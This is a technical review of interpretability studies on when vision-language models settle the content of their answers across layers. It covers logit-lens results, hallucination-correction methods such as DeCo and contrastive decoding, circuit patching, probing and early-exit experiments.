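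Models that reason in text before they answer need more careful testing. Before such a model prints "Wood" as its final answer, it may have written "the fence is made of wood" in its reasoning. Lowercase "wood" could then appear in the middle layers because the model is copying it from that sentence. To find out how the answer forms from the picture, an experimenter would have to examine the layers at the point where the model first writes the word. The word would usually be mid-sentence there, so it would stay lowercase through the upper layers.

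The table sets the results side by side. "Onset" is the depth at which the answer becomes readable, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Model | Base language model | Task | Measure | Onset | Change of surface form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | Vicuna-1.5-13b | GQA | logit lens, last position | about halfway up 40 layers | tested and seen |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | Vicuna-1.5-7b | GQA | logit lens, last position | middle of 32 layers | tested and seen |
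| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-1.5-7b | GQA | logit lens, last position | middle of 32 layers | tested and seen |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b | Llama 3 8B | GQA | logit lens, position that predicts the answer | no layer stated; capitalised form only | tested, not seen |
| Not named | not named | OK-VQA, A-OKVQA | logit lens, last position | no layer stated | tested and seen |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT | Vicuna-1.5-7b | TVBench | probability of true and false options | around layer 20 of 32 | not tested |
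| LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT | Vicuna-1.5-13b | TVBench | probability of true and false options | after video and text combine | not tested |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | Phi-3-mini | TVBench | probability of true and false options | as video and text finish combining | not tested |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | TVBench | probability of true and false options | as video and text finish combining | not tested |
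| LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video, LLaVA-OneVision | not named | three video benchmarks | accuracy with the video blocked | not measured; video hardly needed above 60% of depth | not tested |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | not named | questions about objects in videos | logit lens, video positions | around layer 40, for the object's name | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5 | spoken commands | final token among the top three | 40% in the middle layers, rising from layer 21 of 28 | not tested |
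| Kimi-Audio | not named | spoken commands | final token among the top three | layer 19 of 28, sharp rise at 21 | not tested |

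## Do the upper layers ever change what the answer says?

The upper layers do change what the answer says in at least some cases. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) applies the logit lens to a model that gets the colour of a black apple wrong. The correct word, "black", ranks first from about layer 17 until the final two layers, where "red" overtakes it. The model then prints "red", which is a different answer and not just a different spelling of the same one.

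On the strong reading of Zhang and colleagues' claim, the middle layers fix the content of the answer and the later layers affect only its written form. On the weak reading, the content is usually readable by the middle layers but can still change. If the leading answer changes in meaning after its onset layer, say from "wood" to "Metal", that contradicts the strong reading but fits the weak one. This happens with the apple, so the strong reading doesn't hold for every answer. It could still hold for most answers, so it matters how often such changes occur.

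The switch to "red" builds up gradually, even though it looks sudden. When the same paper reads the attention and feed-forward outputs separately, "red" doesn't rank first in either. It gains a little in many layers until its total passes that of "black", so the layer where "red" overtakes "black" isn't necessarily the one that contributed most to the switch.

Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, as happened to about 8% of the correct next words in GPT-2 Small. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for this overwriting in text models that count characters. It tracks where in the network another answer overtakes the correct one.

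### Objects that are not in the picture

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something the picture doesn't show. Hallucinations are a good place to look for the upper layers changing what an answer says, but Zhang and colleagues excluded them by analysing only correct answers.

In *MLLM can see?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5-7b, which has 32 layers, describe 500 photographs and picked out the objects it had invented. They cut each description just before the invented word, gave the model the picture and the shortened text, and read the next-word probabilities after every layer. For example, if the model had written "Additionally, there is a car" about a picture without a car, they cut the text after "a".

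They tracked only the words that made up the top 90% of the probability at the last layer, and kept only the cases where these words included an object that was in the picture. Then they looked for layers where the real object was more probable than the invented one by a set margin. Most of these layers were between 20 and 28. In their illustrated examples, "umbrella" and "blue" are probable from layer 18, become much less probable from layer 30, and end up less probable than invented details such as "bird" and "green".

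Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations suppress information from the image. When they removed the image, the invented word was still among the likely candidates in 91% of cases. This is consistent with their explanation, but many objects are likely after "there is a", with or without an image. The 91% would be more informative alongside the same figure for objects that were in the image.

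They also trained a linear probe on each layer to tell whether an object named in the text was in the picture. It was right about 80% of the time for absent objects, and accuracy was higher in earlier layers than near the top. But because the text already named the object, the probe tested whether the model could check for a named object, which is easier than coming up with the right one.

Unlike the blinds question, a caption can have several correct next words after "there is a", so a fall in the probability of "umbrella" need not be a mistake. If the caption has already mentioned the umbrella, the upper layers may be lowering the word's score because it would be a repetition, and "bird" may then rank first because no better word is left. Splitting the cases by whether the caption had already mentioned the real object would test this.

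Wang and colleagues kept only errors with a correct alternative among the candidates, so we also can't use their sample to estimate how common late changes are. A fair estimate would require recording the leading content at the onset layer and again at the final layer for every answer to one set of questions.

### Adding an earlier layer back

Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a correction method called DeCo. For each new word, DeCo searches layers 20 to 28 for the one that gives the highest probability to any of the final layer's likely candidates. It then adds that layer's scores to the final ones:

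$$z = z^{(L)} + \alpha\, p_{\max}\, z^{(A)}$$

Here $z^{(L)}$ and $z^{(A)}$ are the scores of all tokens at the last layer and the chosen layer, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability at the chosen layer. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 in the tests.

Suppose "bird" scores 10 and "umbrella" 9 at the last layer, while at layer 25 "bird" scores 4 and "umbrella" 8. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $p_{\max} = 0.7$, the layer-25 scores are multiplied by 0.42 and added to the last layer's scores. "Bird" ends at 11.7 and "umbrella" at 12.4, so the model answers "umbrella".

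If the earlier layer held the same content as the last one, adding its scores could change the spelling but not the object. An improvement in the objects named therefore counts against the strong reading. The formula could also change spelling, for example by raising "wood" above "Wood" at the start of a reply, because the lowercase form may still score higher in the earlier layer.

The table compares ordinary greedy decoding with DeCo and an older method, DoLa. The caption columns give the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better. POPE, the yes/no test about objects, uses the F1 score, which combines how often a "yes" is right with the share of present objects the model finds, so higher is better.

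| Model | Captions: greedy | DoLa | DeCo | POPE: greedy | DoLa | DeCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% | 48.4% | 41.2% | 80.0 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8% | 32.2% | 27.0% | 58.5 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 47.8% | 37.8% | 82.2 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0% | 46.8% | 42.2% | 85.2 | 85.8 | 86.3 |

DeCo does best throughout, but DoLa also improves all four POPE scores, even though it works in the opposite direction. *HTDC* (2026) describes DoLa as contrasting the scores of late layers with those of early ones to bring out what the late layers have added. A gain on POPE is therefore not enough to show that an earlier layer held the right answer.

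The comparison of layers supports DeCo's explanation better. In a 32-layer model, corrections from layers 20 to 28 helped a lot, while those from layers 1 to 16 or 29 to 32 did little. Shifting the chosen layer at random by up to five places also made the results worse. But some of this pattern would appear even if the explanation were wrong. Scores from the top few layers nearly repeat the output, so adding them changes little, and in the lowest layers the logit lens mostly decodes noise.

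A model can also avoid inventing objects by naming fewer. On AMBER, a second caption benchmark, DeCo with greedy decoding cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with hallucinations from 34.3% to 28.1%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 48.9% to 47.5%. With beam search, which compares several candidate sentences, that share fell more, from 50.7% to 46.8%. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) attributes a similar loss with a different correction method to shorter outputs, and limits its corrections to the layers that process the picture. The drop with greedy decoding looks too small to explain all of DeCo's gain, but checking this would require comparing captions of the same length.

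A later method, from *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* (2025), runs the model with and without the image and compares the two next-word distributions at each layer. It treats the layers where they differ most as the ones likely to hold visual facts. This way of choosing layers fits the question better because it at least isolates the effect of the image, whereas a high probability at layer 25 could also come from the wording. In one of the paper's examples, "truck" suppresses the correct word "motorcycle".

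### When a correction only makes the model say "no"

Other methods leave the layers alone and contrast two complete runs. The second run gets a distorted picture or a misleading instruction, so that it hallucinates more. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, gives their general form as $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$, where $z^-$ holds the scores from the second run. For a yes/no question, let $g$ be the lead of "Yes" over "No" in the normal run and $g^-$ the same lead in the distorted run. The corrected lead is then

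$$g + \alpha\,(g - g^-)$$

The method works as intended only if the added term lowers the lead mainly when "Yes" is wrong. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that the shift contains no information about whether a question leads to a hallucination. This holds at every layer, including those where the model already has information about whether the object is present. The paper concludes that the benchmark gains come from changed decoding behaviour.

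A benchmark score can rise even if the correction uses nothing from the pictures. Suppose a model gives a hesitant "Yes" to 100 questions, and the object is absent in 70 of them. Lowering the lead of "Yes" by the same amount for every question turns all 100 answers into "No", which corrects 70 answers and spoils 30.

This is indirectly relevant to DeCo's POPE results, since DeCo adds scores from the same run and chooses a layer for each word. A useful control would add a constant to the score of "No", tuned to produce as many "No" answers as DeCo does. Only DeCo's gain over that control would be evidence that the earlier layers had better content.

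### Five models and two pathways

Patching avoids some of these problems because it changes parts of the network and measures what happens to the answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models with 28 to 48 layers in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. (This is not the Liu of the LLaVA papers.) Their questions came from the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

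They added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance. Then they restored one attention or feed-forward output at a time to its value from the normal run, and measured how far the lead of the correct answer recovered:

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

Liu and colleagues measured each component's effect on $\Delta$, the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. They compared this effect between questions about absent objects that the model got right and those where it wrongly said "yes". They assigned components with a larger effect when the model was right to a grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect when it hallucinated to a hallucination pathway.

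As a separate check, they used the logit lens to measure how much each layer changed the correct answer's lead. The table gives the average change per layer, grouped by the layer's pathway.

| Model | Layers | Right answers: grounding | Right answers: hallucination | Wrong answers: grounding | Wrong answers: hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | +1.62 | −0.68 | −0.79 | +0.46 |
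| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 32 | +0.33 | +0.01 | −0.35 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 40 | −0.14 | −0.29 | +0.23 | +0.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | +0.93 | −1.00 | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | +0.31 | −0.06 | −0.22 | +0.05 |

In every model except Llama-3.2-Vision, the grounding layers raise the correct answer's lead when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues infer that these layers no longer represent the picture faithfully during hallucination. But part of this reversal follows from sorting the questions by whether the model answered correctly. The correct answer must end ahead in the first group and behind in the second, so any layer that strengthens the model's eventual answer will raise the correct answer's lead in the first group and lower it in the second.

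Despite their name, the hallucination layers push towards the correct answer on average when the model is wrong. When the model is right, they push against the correct answer in four of the models, and the push is close to zero in LLaVA. In Qwen3-VL and both InternVL3 models, they look more like layers that reduce the model's confidence than layers that cause errors.

Upper layers clearly influence the content in some of the models. Qwen3-VL's three strongest hallucination components lie between 91% and 100% of the way up, and one of its strongest grounding components lies at 94%. "Yes" and "No" differ in meaning, so a change in the lead between them is a change in content, not formatting. But a layer can shrink a lead without reversing it, and the averages don't show how often "No" led in the middle layers before the model printed "Yes". Plotting the running lead for each hallucinated answer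 would show how often this happened.

The answer's content also doesn't seem to depend on any single layer. On average, restoring a whole pathway at once had about a third of the effect of restoring each of its components separately and adding up the results. The components' contributions therefore overlap heavily, which makes it hard to name a layer at which the model settles its answer.

Across the models, grounding components tend to cluster in the middle and later layers, and hallucination components in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. The evidence that the models share this broad pattern is mostly that statistical tests found no significant difference between pairs of them, which is weaker than showing that they match. Their layer-by-layer profiles have little in common. Correlations between models never exceed 0.33 in absolute value, and two InternVL3 models of different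 sizes are no more alike than unrelated models are.

Liu and colleagues then weakened the hallucination components during normal runs. Wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and overall accuracy dropped by at most two points. That sounds like a nearly free improvement, but overall accuracy should have risen. If half the questions concern objects that are present, as in the sample they used for tuning, the share of present objects that the model accepts is

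$$R = 2A - (1 - H)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy and $H$ is the share of absent objects that the model accepts. Applying this to their figures gives the last column:

| Model | Absent objects accepted | Present objects accepted (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
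| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |

All five models said "yes" less often, whether or not the object was there. Weakening randomly chosen components didn't have this effect in the three models where Liu and colleagues tried it, so the choice of components matters. But a general bias towards "yes" explains the result at least as well as a mechanism that overrides visual information. The same intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the models. It had much less effect on errors about attributes such as colour, the kind of content in "wood or metal?".

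### Evidence that never reaches the answer

A model can also answer wrongly because it doesn't use information it has. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this is in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for questions about colour, material and shape.

Veikherman and colleagues use a probe that reads the image positions. For a yellow car, it applies the logit lens to the patches that show the car and checks whether "yellow" ranks above the other colours at each layer. A simple classifier combines the results from all layers into a yes or no. A second probe uses attention to check whether the model has located the car. If both probes are positive but the model gives the wrong colour, they count the error as a failure to use the evidence.

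By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred although the evidence was there. Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how much more often the probes then failed to find evidence:

$$\text{lower bound} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of errors without detected evidence, clean picture}}{\text{share of errors without detected evidence, noisy picture}}$$

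If the shares were 15% and 60%, the bound would be 75%. The actual bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Both figures rest on the assumption that the probes miss evidence in noisy pictures no more often than they would if the model had never encoded it.

The figures are high, but they don't measure how often the answer reverses in the late layers. The image positions can't draw on the question, so they may hold "yellow" whatever the question is. If that colour information never reaches the question's positions, the wrong answer may lead at the last position from its onset layer to the final layer. The middle layers would then have settled on the wrong content, which is compatible with the strong reading. An error supports the weak reading only if the correct answer led at the last position before the wrong one overtook it.

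Increasing the attention from the text to the object's patches corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained uncorrected.

A word can also disappear from the readings while the information remains. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches at layers 26 to 28 decode as commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, the same patches decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". A similar effect at the last position could make a correct answer seem to disappear in the upper layers.

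### Leaving out the image, or the layers

Efficiency experiments test more directly what the upper layers need. Zhang and colleagues removed the image tokens from the last 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a 40-layer model. Removing them from the last 20 layers left accuracy on the six question types intact and cut inference time by about 40%. The saving is so large because the prompts averaged 2,022 image tokens and only 11 question tokens.

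Yin and colleagues report a similar result for HiMAP, a method that discards image tokens at selected layers. It cuts computation by about 65% without a loss in performance.

Both results show that the upper layers can work without direct access to the image, but not that the answer is already fixed. When the image tokens are removed, the question's positions already hold information from the picture, and the last position can still draw on it. The remaining layers could use that information alone to compare "wood" with "metal", or to overturn a correct choice. For example, a model that had discarded every image token at layer 20 could still change its answer about the black apple from "black" to "red".

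Early exit removes the upper layers by stopping the model after a chosen layer and printing the token that the logit lens ranks first there. If the strong reading is right, case-insensitive accuracy should already match the full model's when the exit is in the middle layers.

Exiting early can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes can offset each other in the accuracy score. An early-exit test should therefore also report how often the early answer matches the full model's. In the invented "wood or metal" example with 1,000 questions, exiting early would lower accuracy by only five points, although 110 answers would differ in content.

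Exiting early would avoid some hallucinations. Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the full model was wrong, and in 62% of them the strongest candidate anywhere in layers 20 to 28 was a real object. But an early exit would apply to every answer, including those that the upper layers would have corrected, so it could make the model less accurate overall even if it fixed most of the errors in that sample.

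Early exit creates a further problem for longer replies. To process a new word, each layer uses its hidden states for earlier words, but the program never computed the states above the exit. A drop in caption quality could come from these missing states rather than from upper layers choosing content. One-word answers avoid this problem, so the GQA questions suit this test, provided the experimenter keeps the wrong answers.
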